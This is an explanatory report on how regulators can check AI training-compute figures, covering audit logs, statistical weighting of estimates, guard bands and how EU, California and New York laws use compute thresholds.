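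The published report would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects the company had classed as unrelated to capability, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that class belonged to capability work, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If the misclassified share were 2%, the chance would be only 45%. The descriptions would have to be clear enough for a reader to spot the mistake. Sampling the log cannot reveal work that is missing from it, so the system still needs a separate check for completeness.

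Dean and Larsen claim that their approach could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company had strong reasons to cheat. This figure is a projection that assumes auditors add further safeguards to the basic system. Dean and Larsen argue that the system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown without them. The projection also assumes that auditors can find computing done outside the logged systems and recognise capability work under another label. They count these two problems among the most worrying, partly because both can arise without explicit deception.

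How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If a company reports that 20% of its compute goes to capability work and the error is 6% of that share, the true share is between about 19% and 21%. If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, the true share could be as high as 26%, which is 30% more than reported.

Such a log would also help an auditor calculate the training compute of a single model. The auditor could follow the links between jobs to add up the compute used for the final run, post-training and synthetic data, then apply whichever accounting boundary the law requires. The log would also need to record utilisation, because converting chip-hours to FLOP depends on it. Without utilisation, the FLOP total could be much less accurate than the chip-hours, even if those were accurate to within 6%.

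Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports where false statements carry penalties, such as in their financial disclosures. Executives who were liable for mistakes would have a reason to check the figures before the auditor arrived. They would also have a reason to look for misreporting they didn't know about, which a purely voluntary report gives them little reason to do.

### Auditors who depend on goodwill

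California has begun to regulate who may carry out AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 will, from 1 January 2029, prohibit anyone from conducting a covered AI audit in the state without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

AB 1405 bars auditors from work in which a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for its subject. Each report must include supporting documentation and describe the audit's limitations. Auditors must also keep their records for at least ten years, which would help a later investigator repeat a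 calculation that proved important.

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of government-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations. They must show expertise in assessing AI risks and report each year on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. The main incentive to have one is that a company sued over harm from its model can cite an SB 813 audit, which is relevant to the case under the law but not conclusive.

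These rules deal most clearly with money and past employment, but an auditor can depend on a developer in other ways. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to models and free tokens to use them. Access probably matters more to METR than a fee would, since it couldn't do the work without it. According to CalMatters, METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories in order to keep working with them.

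METR's record suggests that this pressure hasn't stopped it from criticising developers. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and still received extensive access in August, and in November it said the company's public report had understated the acceleration. But this record includes only reviews that a developer agreed to, and it can't show which questions METR might have pressed harder if it hadn't needed to be invited back.

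In November, an expert panel that Newsom convened proposed that California license these auditors and revoke the licences of any that aren't independent enough. It also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. An assigned auditor wouldn't have to please a developer to get the next job. But the developer could still answer slowly or refuse sensitive requests, so the auditor would also need a legal right to see the records.

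## Rules for deciding when a measurement replaces an estimate

A regulator that has both an outside estimate and a developer's measurement can combine them, giving more weight to the more precise figure, and then ask whether the result is certain enough to act on. In the original example, a research group estimates 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer reports 8 × 10^24. The calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic, but it is harder to check the assumptions behind it, especially that the developer's records are complete.

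The formulas for weighting figures, accounting for losses from mistakes and setting margins around a limit are established statistics. Applying them in this order to AI training compute is only a proposal. The losses and most of the error sizes in the worked examples are invented.

### Checking that the figures describe the same thing

Metrologists have written detailed rules for comparing an uncertain measurement with a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), reproduces the main international guide, JCGM 106:2012. Its procedures apply only to a quantity defined in enough detail to have "an essentially unique true value". Training compute doesn't meet that condition until someone sets the accounting boundary. The invented project described earlier had four correct totals, from 6.0 × 10^24 to 1.95 × 10^25 FLOP,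 depending on the boundary, and the average of any two would not be a meaningful total.

If the regulator knows how the boundaries differ, it can convert one figure before combining the two. Suppose the developer's measurement covers only pre-training and comes to 6.4 × 10^24, and the regulator estimates that the missing work adds 25%. The converted figure is 8 × 10^24. But the conversion adds its own error. If the measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.3 and the conversion by a factor of 1.2, the converted figure is typically off by a factor of 1.38.

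A measurement of compute also can't replace an estimate of capability. Brundage and colleagues note that early rules for frontier AI used pre-training compute to decide which models they covered, and that reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have since become relatively more important. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a wider trade-off between how well an indicator predicts risk and how easy it is to measure. For example, developers can measure compute reliably, though it may be a poor guide to risk. Statistics on how people use a released model are hard to collect but may predict risk well.

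### Weighting by precision

For two unbiased figures with independent, normally distributed errors, the best combination is

y = (w₀y₀ + w₁y₁) ÷ (w₀ + w₁), where w = 1 ÷ u²

Here y₀ is the earlier estimate, y₁ is the measurement, and u is the standard deviation of each one's error. This is called inverse-variance weighting because each weight is 1 ÷ u², so halving u quadruples a figure's weight. The standard deviation of the combined figure is 1 ÷ √(w₀ + w₁), which is always smaller than either original standard deviation. OIML derives both the combined figure and its standard deviation from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief when new evidence arrives.

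Errors in training compute multiply, so the formula applies to the logarithms of the figures. Suppose that one standard deviation is a factor of 3 for the outside estimate and a factor of 1.3 for the developer's measurement. Their natural logarithms are 1.10 and 0.262, which give weights of 0.83 and 14.5. The estimate therefore gets about 5% of the total weight, and the combined value is

8 × 10^24 × 2.5^0.054 ≈ 8.4 × 10^24

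where 2.5 is the ratio of the two figures and 0.054 is the estimate's exact share of the weight. The combined standard deviation is a factor of 1.29. On the logarithmic scale, the European limit of 10^25 FLOP is 0.68 standard deviations above the combined value, so there is about a 25% chance that the true total exceeds the limit.

The table shows how the answer changes with the evidence.

| Evidence | Weight on outside estimate | Combined value (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10^25 |
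|---|---|---|---|
| Outside estimate only | 100% | 2.0 × 10^25 | 74% |
| Developer's measurement only | 0% | 8.0 × 10^24 | 20% |
| Both | 5% | 8.4 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Both, if the outside estimate has Epoch AI's best grade | 13% | 9.0 × 10^24 | 34% |
| Both, if the measurement's typical error is 14% | 1.5% | 8.1 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Outside estimate and an audit with 6% error | 0.3% | 8.0 × 10^24 | Under 0.01% |

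When the two figures are combined, the measurement almost replaces the estimate without anyone having to decide that it should. A measurement gets 95% of the weight once its error is about 4.4 times smaller than the estimate's on the logarithmic scale. The estimate's 5% of the weight still raises the chance that the model is over the limit from 20% to 25%, which could matter in a close case. An estimate with Epoch AI's best grade, meaning it is within a factor of 3 of the true value 90% of the time, would raise that chance to 34%.

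These results hold only if the two errors are independent. Vladimir Nesov's revised estimate for Anthropic's models isn't independent of the company's statement, so combining the two would count the statement twice. Even a modest correlation matters when one figure is much less precise than the other. In the example, the outside estimate should get zero weight if the errors have a correlation of 0.24.

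### The costs of a wrong decision

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a value, such as 10^26 FLOP. When the quantity is uncertain, the regulator also has to decide how likely a breach must be before it acts.

It can make two mistakes. A false alarm puts extra duties on a model that is really under the limit, and a miss leaves a model over the limit without them. Let p be the chance that the model is over. If the regulator treats the model as covered, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

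p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cutoff probability is 50%, and a model with a 25% chance of being over the limit is exempt. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the cutoff is 10% and the same model is covered. The decision for this model changes when a miss is three times as harmful as a false alarm, so the regulator only has to judge whether the ratio is above or below three.

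A more precise measurement can reverse the decision even if the compute figure stays the same. Suppose an audit also finds 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but with a typical error of 6%, which Dean and Larsen project for a heavily safeguarded logging system. The chance of exceeding the limit then falls below 0.01%, under the 10% line, so the model is no longer covered.

The definition of an error margin can have the same effect. The European Commission lets providers report compute to within 30%, but doesn't say how confident they must be in that margin. If 30% is one standard deviation, there is a 25% chance that the model in the example is over the limit. If the true value should lie within the margin 95% of the time, one standard deviation is about 14%, and the chance is 6%. The 10% threshold falls between those results, so the same report would lead to opposite decisions.

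### When a better measurement is worth its cost

An audit is worth buying for this decision only if the result might change the decision. OIML advises weighing the cost of reducing uncertainty against the benefit of knowing the true value better. The cost rule shows how to calculate that benefit.

Suppose a false alarm costs $2 million and a miss costs $18 million. Based on the evidence from the research group and the developer, the regulator treats the model as covered. That decision has a 75% chance of being wrong, so its expected loss is $1.5 million. A perfect audit would remove that loss, so it would be worth up to that amount.

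An audit with 6% error is worth somewhat less because it can still lead to a mistake. If its error is independent of the developer's, there is about a two-thirds chance that the result will bring the probability below 10% and allow the model to be released. Averaged over its possible results, the audit would reduce the expected loss to about $270,000, so the regulator should be willing to pay up to about $1.2 million for it.

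A second outside estimate would be almost no use here. If it were as rough as the first, it would have to come out below about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixteenth of the developer's figure, to bring the probability under 10%. The chance of that is less than 1%. Several more outside estimates might make the file look more thorough, but they would probably not change the regulator's decision.

A precise audit is not always useful. If the developer had measured 3 × 10^24 with the same error, the chance of exceeding the limit would be less than one in 100,000, even after allowing for the outside estimate. The only reason to pay for an audit would be doubt that the developer's figure was honest and complete.

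### Guard bands

The simplest way to use a measurement is to compare it directly with the limit. OIML calls this simple acceptance and warns that the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% when a reading is very close to the limit. A guard band is a margin between the limit and the decision point that makes one kind of mistake less likely.

In one of OIML's examples, a police radar has a standard deviation of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. An officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or above. That margin protects the driver. When the greater worry is accepting something unsafe, the margin goes on the other side of the limit. A common industrial standard sets this margin at two standard deviations, which keeps the chance of wrongly accepting an item to at most 2.3%.

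Given the European Commission's 30% margin, a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't establish whether the true value is above or below the Commission's limit. The developer's figure of 8 × 10^24 falls in that range.

A regulator needs a plan for those cases. OIML describes how a laboratory screens livestock for nandrolone, a steroid that some animals produce naturally. The permitted concentration is 2.00 micrograms per litre, but the laboratory treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or more, which triggers a confirmation procedure. A regulator could use reported compute for screening and audit only the models in the band. It would still need a default for those models in the meantime, and should choose it by comparing the harm each of the two mistakes would do.

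The cost rule can also set the width of the band. With a 10% line and a measurement error of a factor of 1.3, the regulator would clear a model only if the developer's own figure was below about 7.1 × 10^24. With a 6% error, the cutoff would rise to about 9.3 × 10^24. A developer that measured its compute more accurately could therefore train closer to the limit, which gives it a reason to keep good records. If false alarms were instead the worse mistake by the same ratio, the regulator would act only on measurements above about 1.4 × 10^25, or 1.08 × 10^25 with a 6% error.

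Laboratories can also allow for uncertainty without a guard band. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the body that accredits British laboratories, requires them to account for uncertainty directly or indirectly. One indirect way is to cap the uncertainty and then compare the reading with the limit. This works well when the cap is much smaller than the gap between typical readings and the limit. A 30% cap is too loose to help with a report of 9.9 × 10^24.

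A guard band reduces either wrong acceptances or wrong rejections, but increases the other. In OIML's example of a resistor factory, 10 of every 100 resistors are out of tolerance. Inspection with a narrow guard band catches 9 of those 10 but rejects 7 of the 90 good ones. Mistakes are more common when many items lie near the limit. This could be a particular problem for AI, because a developer that wants to avoid extra duties has a reason to plan its training run to end just under the threshold.

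Capability thresholds can have guard bands too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic could establish that a model was below this threshold by showing that it couldn't yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Those tasks are easier than the researcher's whole job, so the test left room for measurement error.

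### Disagreements too large to average

Before combining two figures, a regulator should check whether their stated errors can explain the gap between them. To do this, the regulator divides the difference between their logarithms by √(u₀² + u₁²), the standard deviation expected for that difference. In the worked example, the result is 0.8. Two sound figures with these errors would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time, so the gap is no reason to think either is wrong.

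A result above 2 should happen only about one time in 20, so it is a reasonable point to start an inquiry. If the uncertainty is a factor of 3 for the estimate and 1.3 for the measurement, this threshold corresponds to a roughly ninefold gap. A fourfold gap is enough if the estimate has Epoch AI's best grade. The threshold should be much lower for two calculations from a developer's own records. The two standard methods typically differ by a factor of only about 1.4, so an inquiry should start well before the tenfold gap that Erben and colleagues propose.

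Averaging without this check can give a confident answer that neither source supports. Suppose an auditor finds 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer reports 2 × 10^24, each with a stated error of a factor of 1.3. The weighted average is 6.3 × 10^24, which implies less than a 1% chance that the model exceeds the European limit. But if the auditor is right, the model is almost certainly over the limit. The two figures are more than six standard deviations apart, so at least one must have an error that its stated margin doesn't cover.

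The size of the gap may suggest its cause. A factor of 2 could come from mixing up 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, and a factor of 20 from counting all the parameters of a sparse model instead of the active ones. Investigators who find such a mistake can correct it and return to the weighting formula. If nobody can explain the gap, the regulator should keep both possibilities open and decide which mistake would do more harm.

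### Precise measurements of incomplete records

OIML assumes that the measurer has corrected every significant bias they recognise. A regulator can't safely assume this about a developer's logs, because omissions are easy to make and always lower the total.

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the logs leave out a fifth of the true compute. If they do, the developer's reading of 8 × 10^24 corresponds to a total of 10^25, which is the limit. This possibility raises the chance that the model is over the limit from 25% to about 35%. An audit that measured the same logs to within 6% would leave that chance at about 17%, well above the 10% line, whereas it reduced the chance to almost nothing when no omission was suspected.

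A cruder audit, with an error of 15%, could be more useful if it established that the records were complete. The chance would then fall to about 7%, and the regulator could release the model. Auditors with limited time should therefore often look for missing runs rather than refine the utilisation figure.

Capability tests need similar care, because weak elicitation can hide an ability but can't create one. Bayes' theorem accounts for this when combining a failed test with a forecast from compute, but averaging the two does not. Suppose a model's compute and public scores suggest a 40% chance that it can carry out a certain cyberattack. If a test would reveal the ability only 60% of the time, a failure reduces the chance to 21%. If thorough elicitation would reveal it 95% of the time, a failure reduces the chance to 3%. The second test can replace the forecast for most purposes, while the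 first only adjusts it.

A wide margin below a threshold can make up for some weakness in the testing. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team admitted that the company had significantly under-elicited its models in an evaluation. The commenter argued that the risk was low because the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation probably would not have brought them to those levels. This argument is fair if somebody has estimated the gain from better elicitation, but it weakens as models get closer to the threshold.

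### Developers who publish only good news

Accurate measurements can mislead if developers choose which ones to release. Suppose a model's true total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the limit, and the developer measures it with an error of a factor of 1.3. One measurement has about a 36% chance of coming out below the limit. If the developer commissions three independent measurements and publishes the lowest, the chance rises to 74%. The weighting formula would treat the published figure as an ordinary measurement because it cannot include the ones the developer withheld.

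A developer's decision not to publish a model's training compute can also be evidence that the model is over the limit. Suppose there are 100 models, half of them over the limit, and every developer knows its model's total. Developers publish the figure for 90% of the models under the limit and 10% of those over it. Of the 50 models with no published figure, 45 are over the limit. A regulator that relied on outside estimates for those 50, and ignored the fact that their developers hadn't published, would put the chance that each is over the limit at 50% when it should be 90%. In reality the inference is weaker, because developers also withhold figures to keep them from competitors.

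Developers can currently be selective about what they report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares compute rules in three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on self-reported figures. None of the jurisdictions has an independent technical way to verify that a figure is accurate or that the developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

An AI regulator could prevent developers from reporting only the measurements they like. It could require them to name the method and the accounting boundary before measuring, and then to submit every result. It could also choose which models to audit, using outside estimates to find those near the limit. Medicine had a similar problem with unpublished drug trials, and registering trials before they begin has helped.

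### Letting any one indicator trigger scrutiny

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers, with tighter controls on who can use the higher ones. The framework would assess each system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure where people use it, and its intended use and safety record. It would place the system in the highest tier that any one of these indicates, rather than combining them. A developer therefore couldn't get a lower tier by describing its model as educational if the model's capability indicated a higher one.

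Flagging a model when any one indicator flags it misses few dangerous models but raises many false alarms. Suppose three independent indicators each miss 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If one indicator is enough, only about 3% of dangerous models are missed, but 27% of safe ones are flagged. If all three must agree, only 0.1% of safe models are flagged, but 66% of dangerous ones are missed. Real indicators are not fully independent, so the two rules would differ less in practice. One indicator is enough to justify a cheap follow-up test, but a ban on release needs stronger evidence.

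The drawback is that a good measurement can raise a model's tier but never lower it. Toh and Jain say that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling" because its relationship to capability changes over time. They also say that tests of dangerous capabilities should count most in deciding between the upper two tiers. It isn't clear how both can hold when compute points to the top tier and thorough tests point to the middle one. The higher tier is a sensible default for a first screening, but keeping the model there after a well-elicited test points to the middle tier would ignore the better evidence.

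*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to pause AI training, with compute as the main trigger because tests can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. Broad capability tests would keep the compute threshold up to date but would not be used to clear individual models. If a new model matched the performance of earlier ones with 3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, the threshold could fall accordingly, with a substantial safety margin for errors in the tests. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* raises the possibility that thresholds combining compute and test results could be better than either alone.

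### Using growth in compute to schedule tests

A developer can also use a proxy to decide when to repeat a measurement. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed in full. A model met that standard if effective compute had increased fourfold or if six months of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out capability had accumulated. Effective compute also credits improvements in training methods. Anthropic used elapsed time for the second condition because it had no good measure of how much fine-tuning and similar work added. If a model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing, though a senior official could still order it.

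The two triggers implied a similar pace. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods multiply effective compute by another three to six, effective compute quadruples in about five to six and a half months. The compute trigger also has a statistical advantage over a fixed limit, because it compares two models from the same developer. If the records for both models omit a fifth of the compute used, the ratio is still correct.

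Scheduling tests by compute assumes that capability doesn't jump between tests. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind state this assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where they expect no large jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. They don't assume anything about progress per month, since AI could speed up research. If the pace of progress doubles, as METR found that it roughly had at Anthropic, a six-month interval allows twice as much change between tests. Smooth general progress also doesn't guarantee smooth progress on a specific task, especially one that requires many correct steps in a row.

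A model can also gain abilities after its test. The first version of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) therefore counted a dangerous capability as present if post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost could bring it out. Version 2.2 required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show by measurement that the model was unlikely to reach it without surprising advances in widely available enhancements.

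Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which had reached version 3.1 by April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier rule is still a useful example of combining a proxy with a measurement, because it used compute growth to decide when to test a model and the test results to decide which safeguards the model needed.

### When a proxy can stand in for the outcome

Medicine has long had to decide when a proxy can replace the real outcome. A surrogate endpoint is something doctors can measure early, such as blood pressure, in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as a stroke. Correlation between the two isn't enough to justify the substitution. After a heart attack, people with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients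 who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those given the placebo.

To validate a surrogate, researchers check across many trials whether treatments that improve it also improve the outcome, and by how much. Training compute has mostly passed only a weaker test, which is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A regulator also needs to know what happens to capability when a developer reduces compute to stay under a limit. If the developer replaces some pre-training with reinforcement learning, total compute may fall while capability rises.

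A stronger validation would compare many pairs of models in which the developer had changed the amount of compute or how it was used, and would directly test both models in each pair. Researchers would also have to repeat it as methods changed, because a relationship between compute and capability from before reasoning models may not hold after them, just as a surrogate that works for one class of drugs can fail for another.

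## How laws combine compute thresholds with measurements

Lawmakers have set compute thresholds without waiting for that kind of validation, so it matters what a law allows when a capability test contradicts the compute total. A test may show that a model below the threshold is dangerous, or that one above it is fairly weak. The European Union's AI Act has a procedure for each case, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have neither. A US executive order of June 2026 uses a secret capability test instead of compute. The table also includes SB 1047, a California bill that never became law.

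| Rule | Trigger | Can a capability measurement bring in a model below the line? | Can one release a model above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, if the Commission designates the model | Exceptionally, if the provider proves its case |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | No | No |
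| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | No | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Result on a classified cyber benchmark | There is no compute line | There is no compute line |

### The European presumption

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This presumption is rebuttable, which means it holds until the regulator accepts evidence against it. Compute is therefore only evidence of capability under the Act. On a literal reading, a provider whose own tests showed such capabilities in a model below the threshold would also have to notify the Commission, but the Act doesn't specify a test score that triggers this duty.

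A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's guidelines focus on capability, so a provider might submit actual or forecast test results showing that its model is well behind the leading ones. The Act does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

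The provider bears the burden of proof, so the Commission could reasonably reject a low test score unless the provider shows that the testers tried hard to get a high one.

For a model below the compute threshold, the Commission has to justify the designation using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. They also include proxies such as the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, and training compute, for which cost or energy use can substitute. The Commission can also consider the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A designation could therefore rest on a mixture of measured capability, estimated size and reach.

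This power could settle the dispute over the model whose training compute a research group puts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer puts at 8 × 10^24. The Commission can request the developer's records and, if those are inconclusive, can under certain conditions demand access to the model and evaluate it. If the model matched the most advanced ones in those tests, the Commission could designate it without establishing the compute total. If the model did poorly, the total would still be uncertain but would matter much less.

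Six months or more after a model is designated, its provider can ask the Commission to reassess it if the provider has new and detailed reasons. For instance, the provider could submit better tests than those available at the time.

There appear to be no publicly known cases of a successful rebuttal or an Annex XIII designation. This is weak evidence about how the procedures work, because the Commission's enforcement powers over these models date only from August 2026 and a provider's arguments may stay confidential.

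The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, and the compute used to train those has been growing four- to fivefold a year. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP therefore falls further behind them over time, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But if the concern is a fixed ability, such as carrying out a certain cyberattack, there is reason to lower the threshold, because better methods let developers reach that ability with less compute each year. Capability tests could help with either purpose, but someone still has to decide which purpose the threshold serves.

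### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that meet only the compute threshold have lighter disclosure duties.

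Revenue is the easier of the two tests to check, because accountants usually audit it already. But it is a poor indicator of danger, since a well-funded laboratory with no product could train a very capable model and still have only the lighter duties.

Under SB 53, a capability test cannot change whether a model counts as a frontier model. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not count even if it did better on a test of cyberattacks than every model above the compute threshold, while a weak model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would. Covering the weak model does little harm, because the duties are mostly planning and disclosure, and its developer could report that the model is weak. Missing the capable model is more serious because the state may never hear about it.

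The legislature acknowledged this gap in a finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation (reproduced in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. Being easy to hijack is a real weakness, but SB 53's threshold is a proxy for the ability to cause a catastrophe, which is a different property.

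California and the European Union also count different kinds of computation. SB 53 includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It doesn't mention the computation used to generate synthetic data, which the Commission counts if the data is private. A project ten times as large as the invented one described earlier would total 1.05 × 10^26 operations under the Commission's rules but apparently only 7.5 × 10^25 under California's, which is below the state's threshold.

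### Updating California's line

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, beginning with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department must prefer definitions that let developers know early whether the law applies to them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. The first two criteria favour compute over capability tests, but the third does not clearly favour either. An outsider can test a released model without the developer's help, but would need the developer's logs to verify a compute total to within 30%.

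The department can only recommend changes to the definitions. Earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General make those changes by regulation, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final law leaves them to the legislature. Lawmakers could act on the first review during 2027, but an ordinary California law passed that year wouldn't take effect until January 2028, 27 months after SB 53 was signed.

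The threshold could become much too high in that time. If methods improve three- to sixfold a year, as assumed earlier, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in September 2025 would take only about 2 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^24 by January 2028. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which generally supports the law, warns that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models while catching older, wasteful ones. It uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, which would put the figure at about 3 × 10^25. Even at that rate, the threshold would be more than three times too high by January 2028, the first realistic date for changing it.

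### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It set a separate, much lower cost threshold for models distilled from such a model. Later amendments brought its scope close to California's, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million. As in California, a model's test results don't affect whether the law covers it.

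The states differ more on reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank CSIS, notes that RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53's deadline depends on the incident's severity. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The dollar threshold in SB 1047

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill valued the computation at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so the cost didn't depend on whether a developer rented or owned its chips. In effect, the cost threshold was a second compute threshold that changed with cloud prices.

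At $2 per chip-hour, a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, so any model over the compute threshold would also have exceeded the cost threshold. If the price fell to $1, the same run would cost $69 million, and a developer could use up to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before the bill applied. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the dollar amounts would also have risen with inflation from 2026. Falling chip prices and rising dollar limits would both have loosened the rule while better methods made each operation more productive. This is good for small companies that want to stay exempt, but it is a poor way to track capability.

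The bill would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, which would have been faster than waiting for the legislature. It would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, while SB 53 and RAISE apply only to developers. The state could have used those companies' records as a second source to check a developer's compute total.

In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. He asked for an approach based on evidence about what AI systems can do. SB 53, the law that resulted a year later, still used a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

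### A capability test in place of compute

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a federal compute threshold by requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute figure.

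The order instead requires officials to develop a classified process for testing AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and the security of military networks, decides which models qualify. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set this up. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects models to be designated through a classified process rather than public rule-making.

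The order sets no compute threshold, so a small model can qualify and a large one can be excluded if it scores poorly. The order also addresses part of the timing problem, because developers can ask the government to assess a model that is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

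All of this is voluntary, and the order bars using this part of it to create a licensing or pre-approval requirement. This makes the arrangement a weaker substitute for a compute threshold, because a developer that suspects its model would qualify can decline to submit it, and the order doesn't require the developer to disclose how much compute it used. The government might still test the model after release, but by then it would be too late to limit access.

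Keeping the benchmark secret makes developers less likely to train on the test questions, by accident or otherwise. But it also prevents outsiders from checking for the faults that have turned up in public tests, such as broken tasks and weak elicitation. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so the order offers no way to designate a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking.

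### The case for compute as a first filter

In a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. It correlates with capability, a developer can calculate it before training, and an outside party can in principle verify it. It also tends to exempt small developers, who can't afford large runs. But they don't think compute should decide which safeguards a model needs. In their scheme, crossing the threshold triggers notification and evaluation, and the results inform the safeguards.

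In 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly found compute the most attractive cost-based threshold, preferably combined with other measures. It considered thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but saw practical problems with them.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, disputes the first step of this argument in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often beat much larger old ones, and techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use improve a model without adding much to its training compute. If governments use compute thresholds anyway, she recommends setting them relative to the models released each year, not at a fixed number, and combining them with other indicators of risk.

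Hooker's examples are good evidence against ranking models by compute, particularly models from different years. They are weaker evidence against Heim and Koessler's proposal, because a filter can work despite many false alarms if the next step is a test. It must still have few misses, since nobody tests the models it lets through. One drawback of a relative threshold is that a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would exceed it, because that would depend on what its competitors did that year.

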